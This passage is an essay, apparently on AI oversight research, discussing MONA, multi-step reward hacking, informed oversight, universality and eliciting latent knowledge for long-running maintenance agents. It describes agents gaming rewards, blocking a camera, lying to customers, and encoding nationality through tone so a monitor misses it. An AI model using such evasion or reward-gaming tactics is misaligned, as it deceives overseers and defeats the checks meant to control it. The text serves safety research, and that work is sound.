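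Even the best of eight models scored only about 0.52 out of 1 for identifying those decisions. Sun and colleagues then used an ordinary program to reorganise the recordings, without any further training. The program grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed, arranged these groups by task, and kept links to the original evidence. This is similar to dividing a run by subject instead of by time. Reorganising the recordings improved the scores of seven of the eight models, though the models still missed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 0.38 to 0.48.

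Work that looks finished is especially hard to judge. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven models on long recordings of computer use, with instructions that differed only in small details from what the recorded person had done. The models had trouble noticing when a run that looked complete had missed a requirement, and giving them tools did not reliably help. If an earlier agent trained a new one on such judgments, the new agent would learn to make its work look complete.

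*Transect* (2026) points out that few people have the expertise to review long recordings. An earlier agent could do much of the reading, but its help may make people less careful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people making judgments with access to an AI that was usually, but not always, right. It was difficult to find a useful way to help them further. Someone overseeing an agent that judges most hours of maintenance correctly would be in the same situation.

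The gap in ability between the earlier agent and the new one also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker model oversaw a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at the same gap in ability, but oversight became less successful in all four games as the gap grew. This is another reason to keep each round of training short, so that the previous agent is never far behind the one it helps to judge.

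Developers could directly test whether people judge recordings better with an earlier agent's help. They could plant faults like those in AgentMonBench in a few dozen eight-hour recordings, then give two groups of engineers the same amount of time to judge the recordings, one with the agent's help and one without. If the group with help did not find clearly more of the faults, there would be little reason to trust the same help with 16-hour recordings.

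## Should the overseer see what happened after an action?

An overseer should study what happened after earlier agents' actions, but should be wary of scoring an action by its own results if the agent can influence how good those results look. An overseer who sees only hour 3 of the maintenance job may approve of the change that drops the time zone from payment dates, while one who has seen the wrong charges in hour 50 will not. But if the agent instead uses hour 3 to redirect customers' complaints to a folder nobody reads, the complaints will have stopped by hour 50. An overseer who sees this will probably reward the work that led up to it, though one who sees only hour 3 has little reason to.

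This matters for the training loop because the value estimate $V_k$, which helps score every new segment, comes from the outcomes of old jobs.

### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

Deleting a failing test so that the rest pass is a *single-step* reward hack, because that one action is enough to earn a high score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) calls a hack *multi-step* if at least two of its steps were needed and none would have been enough alone. Redirecting complaints is part of a multi-step hack. It earns nothing in hour 3, and leaving bugs in the billing system would normally bring complaints, but doing both lets the agent skip difficult repairs and still score well.

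Developers choose how much work counts as one step, which could be a single command or an hour of maintenance. Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch because early steps can weaken the evidence about later ones or take the agent into a situation no overseer has seen.

### How MONA works

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, removes the incentive for multi-step hacks without requiring the overseer to recognise them. Myopic optimization does not pass later rewards back to earlier actions. Non-myopic approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful an action will be for the rest of the job, made without seeing what happened after it.

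Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $t$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T\,\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step. MONA trains it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_t + A(s_t, a_t)\,\right],$$

where $A(s_t, a_t)$ is the overseer's approval of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step, which may cost some performance. If the overseer thinks that backing up the database before changing it is wise, the backup earns approval immediately. Redirecting complaints earns approval only if it looks like a good idea in hour 3.

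MONA is easy to add to existing training. Developers let the agent finish its runs as usual, cut each recorded run into single steps, and add the overseer's approval to each step's reward. They then train on every step as if it were a complete task.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent acting in hour 3 has an incentive to control every state and reward from then until the end of the job, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces, and the reward and approval for that action. The proof uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards that action's score. In MONA, no such path runs through hour 4 or later.

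MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, because the agent can still gain by making its action look more useful than it is. The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks, since the agent might find one by accident if each step looks good by itself.

MONA also has a version with a longer horizon. The agent trains on the rewards for the current step and the next $M$ steps, and approval covers whatever comes after them:

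$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M} r_{t+M} + A(s_{t+M+1}, a_{t+M+1})\,\right].$$

Apart from the discount, this is the loop's objective $J_k$ with approval in place of $V_k$. The main difference is therefore that the last term comes from an overseer's judgment here, while in the loop it comes from recorded outcomes.

A longer horizon usually makes the agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one path gives 1 point, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and scores 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and scores −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. A developer who doubles the horizon could therefore see the agent get worse before it gets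 better.

Lengthening the segments also weakens MONA's protection. With one-hour segments, redirecting complaints in hour 3 to look good in hour 50 is a multi-step hack, and the agent has no incentive to try it. With 64-hour segments, both hours fall within the same segment, and training rewards the hack unless the overseer notices it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do unacceptable damage.

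### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with language models and one in a simple simulated world. In the language-model tasks, the MONA agents and the ordinary agents received the same feedback and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that always gave that answer. This agent had a high measured score but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.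 The MONA agent had a lower measured score but did much better on the held-back tests.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the researchers, why a MONA agent would not write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests probably rated thorough ones slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a scorer that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for making the second step easier, but part of its success may have come from the scorer favoring thorough tests.

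The loan task tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent read a loan application, summarised it, and then decided whether to accept it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, including indirect ones. The researchers generated the applications so that accepting everyone whose income exceeded their expenses would be right 70% of the time, while deciding by nationality would be right 100% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

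$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality.

It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, which made accepting the right answer, the agent described her debts as very low compared with her income. When the application listed her as English, the agent emphasized how little money she had left. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

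The third task used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera watching the hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the run. The agent gained 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 points on every other step. It could score higher by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Approval measured how many points a policy that did the task as intended would go on to earn from each position.

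With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent learned to push in one box. As the horizon grew, it started blocking the camera, first from the positions where that took the fewest steps. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did the job without hacking. Lindner told Filan that this range was about 5 to 15 steps. He also considered random errors fairly harmless compared with consistent ones, which matters because a value estimate or a human overseer is likely to repeat the same mistake.

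MONA could also remove a hack the agent had already learned. When the researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera, it learned to push in one box when trained with MONA, in about as many steps as a policy trained from scratch.

### When an old policy finishes the run

Farquhar and colleagues then ran a version of the loan task that resembles training with recordings. They gave each summary to a *frozen* policy, one that no longer changes during training, instead of asking a model to judge it. The frozen policy decided whether to accept the application, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. They still trained the agent on one step at a time.

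The hack returned quickly even when a frozen policy made the decisions. In the ordinary version, the same agent writes the summary and makes the decision, so training can develop a code between the two steps. A frozen policy cannot learn a code, which might make this version seem safe. However, the agent again varied the tone of its summaries according to the applicant's nationality, and the frozen policy's decisions followed it.

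The frozen policy did not have to learn anything, because a favourable description makes almost any reader more likely to accept an application. Suppose it accepts 80% of applications with a favourable summary and 20% of those with a critical one. For a Welsh applicant, whom the scoring says it should accept, a favourable summary earns on average

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6,$$

and a critical one earns −0.6. For an English applicant, these scores are reversed. If a neutral summary leads to acceptance half the time, it earns 0 for both. Training on these scores teaches the agent to praise Welsh applicants and criticise English ones, even though it never trains on a decision of its own.

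In terms of the theorem, the frozen policy restores a path that MONA had removed. The summary affects the frozen policy's decision, the decision affects the score, and the score is now the approval for the summary, so the agent again has an incentive to control something that happens after its step.

The experiment does not show that finishing a run with an old policy always brings hacks back. The score in the loan task was wrong by design, since it rewarded decisions based on nationality. With a score that captured what the designers wanted, the frozen policy would have passed back useful information. The task also had only two steps, and the agent only had to convey which of two nationalities an applicant had.

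The camera task shows that an old policy can be harmless even with a flawed score. Approval in that task also measured how much a fixed policy would go on to earn, but that policy always stopped after one box, so blocking the camera gained nothing. The important difference is whether the old policy will unknowingly finish what the new agent starts. Suppose the maintenance agent hides a password in hour 3 to use in hour 50. An old policy that takes over in hour 4 will not look for the password, so hiding it earns nothing. Redirecting complaints does raise the score, because the old policy only has to keep working while the complaints pile up unread.

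### Three ways to use a recording

Farquhar and colleagues tested only one way of using earlier agents' work, having an old policy finish the new agent's run. Developers of the maintenance agent would do the same if they let $\pi_k$ finish the job after each new segment and added the result to the segment's score. The training loop needs such recordings to keep $V_k$ accurate, but the same recordings would show that redirecting complaints is followed by high scores.

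A second use is to fit $V_k$ to the outcomes of old jobs and use its prediction instead of finishing the current one. The loan experiment did not test this, but the incentive should be similar, because replacing the old policy's runs with an accurate prediction of their average score does not change which actions look best.

A value estimate offers some protection if it lacks the information a hack needs. Suppose $V_k$ learns from old loan recordings in which the tone of a summary had nothing to do with nationality. If it is given both the summary and the application, it can learn that favourable summaries of Welsh applicants score well. If it is given only the summary, it cannot tell which applicants to favour, so an agent trained on its predictions has no reason to write differently about them. Developers could hide some information from $V_k$, but this works only when they know in advance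 what the agent should not use. They would not think to hide the location of the complaints folder, for example.

Repeated rounds also remove much of the protection a short horizon gives against multi-step hacks. Suppose that in 1 of 100 jobs the agent accidentally redirects complaints while tidying the company's mailboxes. Those jobs get unusually high scores, so $V_k$ learns to predict high scores after complaints are redirected, and the next policy learns to redirect them every time. This can happen even with a one-hour horizon. The proof that each policy improves on the last holds for any score the overseer gives, including a mistaken one. With an exact value estimate and enough rounds, the loop can learn the same multi-step hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning.

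*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the closest test of a fitted estimate so far. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with two simple classifiers trained on samples from recorded runs. One predicted whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would hack, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. In the original experiment, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with exact approval and hacked 91.5% of the time with ordinary training.

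This is weak evidence that fitted approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as hacks, while the danger in the maintenance job comes from hacks nobody has labelled.

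A third way to use recordings is for the overseer to study old jobs and then judge new actions without seeing their results. An overseer who has traced wrong charges back to missing time zones can mark down any change that drops a time zone, without waiting for hour 50. No experiment has tested this, but it should be safer than using $V_k$, because a high score in an old recording affects the new agent only if the overseer concludes from it that a similar action is a good idea. For example, an overseer who finds that jobs went well after the agent redirected complaints can look into why, and then disapprove of redirecting them.

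Studying old jobs can still backfire if the overseer learns which actions lead to high scores without learning why. In the interview, Filan pointed out that MONA is safe if the overseer does not foresee that a hack will lead to a good result, or foresees it and recognises the hack. The danger is that the overseer correctly expects a good result but does not see that the agent will get it by bad means. Lindner agreed, but thought this case less likely than the other two. It seems more likely when the overseer has an archive of scored recordings, because the overseer can learn in an afternoon which actions lead to high scores, but learning why takes much longer.

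### Six ways to construct approval

How much an agent can gain from a hack depends on how closely approval follows the real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the database change in hour 3.

| Where approval comes from | In the maintenance job | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves | An engineer asks whether the change would help if she took over now | The agent gets no credit for plans the engineer could not carry out |
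| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | She asks whether the change would help a capable agent | She may misjudge the change, or the agent may persuade her |
| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Traders bet on the job's final score | Traders may foresee that a hack will score well and not mention that it is a hack |
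| The overseer finishes the job, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | She takes over a copy of the systems | She may complete a hack without realising it |
| The agent finishes the job in a simulator | The agent works on in a copy with simulated customers | Most hacks return, except those that depend on something missing from the simulator |
| The agent finishes the job for real and the overseer passes the rewards back | The overseer waits for hour 64 | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

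Farquhar and colleagues expect the second way to be right in many cases, and used it in their main language-model experiments. They treat the frozen policy as an example of how the fourth can go wrong. By the same reasoning, $V_k$ belongs between the fourth and the fifth, because it predicts how an old version of the agent would finish the job.

Nobody has tested the whole ranking in a realistic task, and it may not hold everywhere. For example, a good simulator that leaves out the company's mailboxes would give the agent no reason to redirect complaints, but a prediction market might give it one. In that case the simulator would be safer, even though it ranks lower.

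### Judging each action after seeing the full run

As a compromise, the overseer can watch the whole run and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended this in a 2020 exchange with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had argued that overseers who must judge actions immediately lose too much information. For example, it is hard to tell whether an email was a good idea before anyone has replied, or how good a speech is before hearing the audience. Shah answered that overseers could wait until the full run had been recorded, and that training would still be myopic as long as it did not pass rewards from one action back to earlier ones.

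Shah argued more broadly that people are better at judging actions than at writing down rewards for outcomes. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because that earned more points than racing. A person approving each action would not have approved of the circles. Shah thought small mistakes in a reward could make a disastrous plan score highest, while small mistakes in approval were unlikely to.

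Ngo replied that letting the overseer see the full run brings back multi-step manipulation. Suppose the agent spends ten steps misleading the overseer into thinking that the eleventh state is excellent. An overseer who has watched the full run will approve of all ten steps, and training will reinforce them. Training no longer passes rewards back to earlier steps, but the overseer now does so by approving of those steps because of what followed. In the maintenance job, the overseer sees that complaints have stopped by hour 50, looks for what the agent did right, and approves of the reorganised mailboxes in hour 3.

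Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation that takes a certain number of actions, the overseer should judge the run before it reaches that number. But he pointed out that rewards also fail in many ways that do not involve manipulation, such as the boat going in circles. Ngo came to see judging after the full run as a compromise worth exploring. It recovers some of the lost information but leaves more room for manipulation.

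The MONA paper agrees with Ngo here and rules out approval based on what the action led to. Shah still allows a small exception. In the discussion of a companion post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, he recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks the wrong link, the overseer sees the wrong page appear and can mark the click down. In the maintenance job, the overseer would see the test results from straight after the database change, but not the state of the company two days later.

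Ngo's second objection applies even if the overseer sees no results. To judge the first paragraph of a novel, the overseer has to imagine how the rest will go. If the rest would contain propaganda that persuades the overseer, imagining it in enough detail may also persuade the overseer, who would then approve of the first paragraph more than they should. Ngo argued that predictions vague enough to avoid this problem would also be too vague to train a capable agent.

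Filan raised a version of this with Lindner. Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could in principle earn the most approval, but doubted that training would find it. Its early steps would have to look better than honest ones before any manipulation had happened. Filan suggested that an agent might learn to manipulate gradually. It could stumble on a chemical that makes the overseer slightly euphoric, and the overseer might then approve the next dose because they expect to enjoy it. Lindner had no general answer, but said that in such a case the future reward was already influencing the approval.

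Ngo's second objection is probably strongest for plans that nobody has tried. An experienced engineer can judge most database changes without imagining the next 47 hours in detail, because she knows that changes without a backup tend to end badly. Her approval is based on many past outcomes, none of which the current agent could have influenced.

### The case for hindsight

Withholding results has its own danger, because an agent can also influence what the overseer expects to happen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advise customers. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation says that two of them do. The customer gives it a high rating and learns only later that the claim was false.

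Liang and colleagues simulated such conversations with a larger language model as the customer, and separately scored how well the purchase met the customer's needs. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero.

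In their alternative, *hindsight feedback*, the larger model simulated the purchase and what the customer discovered afterwards before giving a rating. With this feedback, both satisfaction and the score rose during training. The results were similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses, and hindsight training also did better in a study with human participants.

The lie about the television is a single-step hack, so MONA would not have prevented it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight feedback can help with such hacks, but warn that it encourages multi-step ones. For future systems much more capable than people, they would rather withhold the results and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer more help.

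Two other papers make a more general case for using outcomes. *Position* (2026) argues that an agent can win approval by producing whatever the rater likes, but can cheat an outcome score only by exploiting the gap between the outcome and its measurement. Developers can narrow that gap by fixing the measurement before the agent starts. *Future-as-Label* points out that a model judging another model's forecast usually has the same information and may share its biases, whereas the eventual outcome adds new evidence.

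However, measurements can differ widely from outcomes when the agent works in the same place as the measuring equipment, which is the whole subject of the camera task. The chatbots in Liang and colleagues' experiments could mislead the customer, but they could not change the television. The simulation could therefore determine whether the television was 8K without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot had nothing to gain from lying about it. A simulation of the maintenance job has to account for the agent's code, so an agent might learn to write code that exploits the simulation's mistakes.

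Hindsight feedback and the frozen loan policy are otherwise alike. In both, the agent takes one step, a fixed model responds, and the result determines the agent's score. Showing the television result made the chatbot more honest because that result was close to what the designers wanted. The loan result rewarded decisions based on nationality, so using it taught the agent to pass on nationality without the monitor noticing.

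The maintenance job has outcomes of both kinds. The bank keeps its own record of when each payment arrived, which the agent cannot edit. Showing the overseer a comparison of those records with the company's database in hour 50 would expose the missing time zone and give the agent little to tamper with. The number of complaints should not count toward the agent's score unless someone outside the agent's reach collects the complaints.

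## What must the overseer understand?

An overseer must know everything the agent knows that is relevant to whether an action is good, and seeing everything the agent sees doesn't guarantee this. In the maintenance job, an engineer can read every line of the encryption routine that the agent writes in hour 20 and still approve it because she doesn't recognise a flaw. If the agent recognises the flaw, training may reward it for work that it could have told her was bad.

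Christiano calls the task of closing this gap *informed oversight*. In one of his examples, an agent is asked to produce original art, and the overseer may think a painting excellent without realising that the agent copied it from an obscure artist. If the agent looked up the original during the job, the overseer can check what it looked at. But if the agent memorised the original in training, nothing in the run shows where the painting came from. An overseer who has never seen the original won't recognise the copy, even if they are a better judge of art than the agent.

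The stakes are higher when an agent defends a computer system. Even if the overseer can see every bit that enters or leaves, a small gap in understanding can hide an attack, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can cause enormous trouble. If the overseer gives a high reward whenever there is no sign of a break-in, training favours any action that leaves no sign, including disabling the alarms.

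### Why not reject whatever the overseer does not understand?

Wei Dai asked Christiano this question. Dai accepted that such a rule would limit the agent to what its overseer can follow, but thought amplification could raise that limit later. Christiano replied that the overseer might never catch up. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, like the unusual order of database updates in the earlier example. By the time an overseer understands why that order works, a more capable agent will have found methods that are even harder to understand. A developer who insists on understanding everything would always use a weaker agent than a less careful competitor.

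It is also unclear what it would mean to understand an action. An engineer who approves a library update knows that it fixes a bug, but not everything else it will do on thousands of customers' computers. Every action has consequences that nobody foresees, so a rule against actions with unforeseen consequences would forbid all actions.

Dai then suggested that the agent could explain itself. This will often work. If the agent points out that two tables share a lock, the engineer can check in a minute why the order matters. But sometimes the overseer needs help to see why an action is *bad*, and an agent trained for approval has no incentive to explain that. A second agent could explain it, but this leads to debate and its difficulties. The agent may also be unable to explain its choice, for example if it favours the unusual order because of a complicated pattern across thousands of earlier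 jobs.

Dai asked why, in that case, the overseer couldn't simply see that the action works. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because a system with disabled alarms also appears to work.

Dai pointed out that people make this mistake without AI. Someone with a faulty intrusion detector might try several defences, notice that one stops the alarms, and install it everywhere, without realising that it only blinds the detector. Christiano accepted that overseers cannot avoid relying on the fact that similar actions worked in the past, and that this carries the same risk even when they judge an action before seeing its results. But he thought that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or found them through a very powerful search. Training is such a search, because it may try millions of defences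 where a person might try five, and keep whichever blinds the detector best.

### What old recordings add

Dai suspected that the overseer's real disadvantage was its lack of memory. Training changes the agent a little with every segment, so the agent retains something from all of them, while an overseer starts each judgment with the same fixed knowledge. He suggested giving the overseer the past training data. Christiano agreed that this gives some hope of solving the problem, but saw no guarantee that the overseer could use the data as well as the agent does.

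An archive of recordings is especially useful for finding out how often an action visibly fails. Suppose earlier agents updated the tables in the unusual order in 300 typical jobs, and nothing went wrong. If the method failed 1% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 jobs. The engineer can therefore be fairly confident that the method rarely fails visibly, even if she doesn't know why it works.

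The archive cannot rule out failures that would not show up in it. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the method is sound and $B$ the hypothesis that it fails only in ways the recordings don't show. Both predict 300 clean recordings, so

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{recordings})}{P(B \mid \text{recordings})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(B)}.$$

If the engineer thought $G$ was 99 times as likely as $B$ before she opened the archive, she should still think so after 300 clean recordings, or 300,000. To learn more, she needs a different kind of evidence, such as a specialist's review of the code.

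One critic of Christiano's work worried that the probability of something like $B$ could be almost 50%. Christiano asked where that figure came from, and added that a system reliable only when someone checks it becomes catastrophic only if it is also working to push things off course. The maintenance agent could cause a lesser version of this problem without intending any harm. If skipping unchecked work saves time, training will reward skipping it.

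### How much does the overseer need to know?

The overseer does not have to know everything. Christiano suggests aiming for a reward that captures people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell". If the agent expects two outcomes to earn the same reward, it should not be able to predict which one people would prefer.

Suppose two encryption routines both earn 50 points, and one has a flaw that neither the overseer nor the agent can detect. The reward is wrong, but the agent cannot exploit the error and would choose the flawed routine only by chance. If the agent can tell the routines apart but the overseer cannot, the reward no longer meets Christiano's standard. For example, flawed routines might be slightly quicker to write, and the agent could learn to write them every time.

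An overseer who knows everything relevant that the agent knows would meet the standard. Let $U$ be the true value of what follows an action, and let the reward be the overseer's expectation of it, $R(a) = \mathbb{E}_O[U \mid a]$. If the agent prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ because its reward is higher, the overseer expects $a_1$ to turn out better. If people would still trust the overseer's estimate after learning everything the agent believes, they should expect the same, so the agent has made the choice they would want.

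### Universality

Christiano's writing on *ascription universality* turns this kind of trust into a stronger condition, which covers every question and not only those that affect the reward. Let $\mathbb{E}_O$ be the overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_A$ the agent's, and $\mathbb{E}$ those of the people deciding whether to rely on the overseer. The overseer *epistemically dominates* the agent if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

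$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_O, \mathbb{E}_A)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_O[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_O, \mathbb{E}_A)\big].$$

Suppose the overseer gives last night's backup a 95% chance of being restorable. The developers then learn that the agent, which wrote the backup script, gives it a 20% chance. If this makes the developers less confident in the backup than the overseer is, the overseer does not dominate the agent.

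The agent may never have stated its 20%, so the definition also needs a way to *ascribe* beliefs to it. The developers can ask the overseer what it believes. For the agent, the definition covers every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs, including inferring them from its behavior. If the agent makes an extra copy of the database before every risky change, for instance, the developers might infer that it distrusts the backups. A method is unreasonable if the method, rather than the agent, does the hard work of finding the answer. For example, it would be unreasonable to conclude that a program knows Fermat's Last Theorem because it answers "yes" to every question.

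An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation it judges while needing only slightly more computing power than that computation. In practice, Christiano would help the overseer by letting it study the agent's weights and training data.

An overseer can match some kinds of agent knowledge more easily than others. Suppose an agent predicts poker games using the rule that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies. An overseer with the same data can test the rule and follow the agent's deductions. If the agent instead simulates the whole room atom by atom, the overseer also has to work out which atoms are Bob. The hardest case is a method that makes good predictions for no reason anyone can follow. Christiano hopes that connecting the quantities inside such a method to familiar things would not be much harder than finding the method, but he calls this discussion speculative.

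The same critic argued that the overseer would then have to reverse-engineer the agent, which would make training a slow way of programming by hand, unable to compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know only the facts the agent knows, and doesn't need to fully understand how it works. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand. This is convincing for linear regression, but a language model has learned far more facts than its user could list.

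Another difficulty, which Evan Hubinger pointed out in *Nuances with ascription universality*, is that an agent's behaviour may depend on something that only an earlier system knew. Suppose the policy from round 2 works out that redirecting customers' complaints raises its score, and later policies learn the habit without the reasoning. An overseer who examines the policy from round 5 may find no belief about complaints. Hubinger proposes considering the beliefs of every system that helped create the agent, so developers should keep the policy from every round along with its recordings.

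### Getting a model to report what it knows

An earlier agent can read far more recordings than a person. It also trained on much of the same data as the new agent, so it probably has much of the same knowledge. But that knowledge helps the overseer only if the earlier agent reports it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to train a model to report what it has learned.

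Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. A model predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and a search picks the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict these videos correctly, the model must in some sense represent what happened to the diamond or the camera. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI learns to get around them.

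The first method in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is very similar to learning from recordings of earlier agents. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can tell what happened and can answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train a *reporter*, an addition to the model that uses the model's internal computations, to give the same answers as people. They hope it will also answer honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

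Two different kinds of reporter could do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the model knows into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened. But if the stronger AI swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

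Mistakes in the training answers make the human simulator more likely. If people answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 980 of their answers, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Adding recordings with the same kinds of mistakes would favor the simulator even more. A reporter trained on eight-hour maintenance recordings could become very good at giving the answers engineers expect, and then repeat the engineers' mistakes on 64-hour recordings.

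Better answers would help expose a reporter that only imitates an ordinary reviewer. An engineer could secretly plant a fault and answer the questions herself, and such a reporter would get them wrong. But a reporter that imitates the best-informed engineer would pass this test and still miss a fault that no engineer understands. AI assistants could teach the engineers more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this could be too expensive. For example, training a model to predict how a protein folds may cost much less than training one that can also explain why.

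These objections come from a search for a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible way to fail was enough to reject a proposal. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that an ordinary reporter would turn out honest, since translating what the model already knows may be the most natural way to answer. Their argument does not show how likely the human simulator is in practice.

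Progress since then has been mostly mathematical. A personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the current plan at ARC, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote their report. ARC would analyse a model's weights to estimate how often it will behave catastrophically, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This could reveal failures too rare to find by testing. If an agent sabotages one job in a million, a test of 1,000 jobs has a 99.9% chance of missing the sabotage.

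ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network. For typical networks with random weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than running the network on random inputs. But training adds structure that random weights lack, and the researcher says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. A tool for detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons would be particularly useful to an overseer. ARC has mostly set that work aside, and nobody has yet stated the goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.

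The plan also involves watching the network throughout training. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its finished code would reveal nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's workings can be similarly hidden in its weights, studying the final policy might be hopeless. Developers who train in rounds could save many versions of the policy within each round, which takes few resources compared with training.

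Other researchers are building AI assistants to help people understand AI systems. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* presents the agenda of one research organisation, Transluce. One commenter praises the approach but asks how to train these assistants when nobody can easily check their findings, for example when a reward hack fools expert programmers. The commenter also asks how well the assistants would hold up under the optimisation pressure they would face in the training loop.

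### Choosing segments the overseer can judge

For now, developers should train the agent only on segments that the overseer can judge accurately. They can find the limit by planting faults in segments of different lengths and measuring how many the overseer catches. Suppose an agent gains $g$ points from a fault that the overseer misses and loses $p$ points for one that the overseer catches. If the overseer catches a share $d$ of the faults, they don't pay on average as long as

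$$d\,p > (1-d)\,g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{g}{g+p}.$$

If an agent gains 5 points for an undetected fault and loses 15 for a detected one, the overseer has to catch more than 25% of faults for them to lower the agent's expected score. If the overseer catches 90% in eight-hour segments, 70% in 16-hour segments and 20% in 32-hour segments, the developers should stop lengthening the segments at 16 hours. The value estimate would have to cover the rest of the job.

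Raising the penalty to 45 points would lower the required share to 10%, so 32-hour segments would seem acceptable. But overseers also penalise good work by mistake. If they wrongly penalise a sound but unusual method 10% of the time, the method loses 4.5 points on average, and the agent will stop using it unless its advantage is larger. No penalty helps against faults that the overseer never catches. Engineers cannot plant faults they don't understand, so the measured share of faults caught will probably be too high.

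The right length also depends on the work. An overseer may be able to judge 16 hours of routine library updates but not one line of encryption code. Shortening the segment won't make the encryption code easier to judge, so it would be safer to have the agent use a well-tested encryption library than to let it write its own. Segments can also be too short, as when reviewers who each saw a different hour approved the two steps that together exposed customers' email addresses. A segment should contain a whole change, including its tests and any later step that alters who can see the result.

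### Move 37

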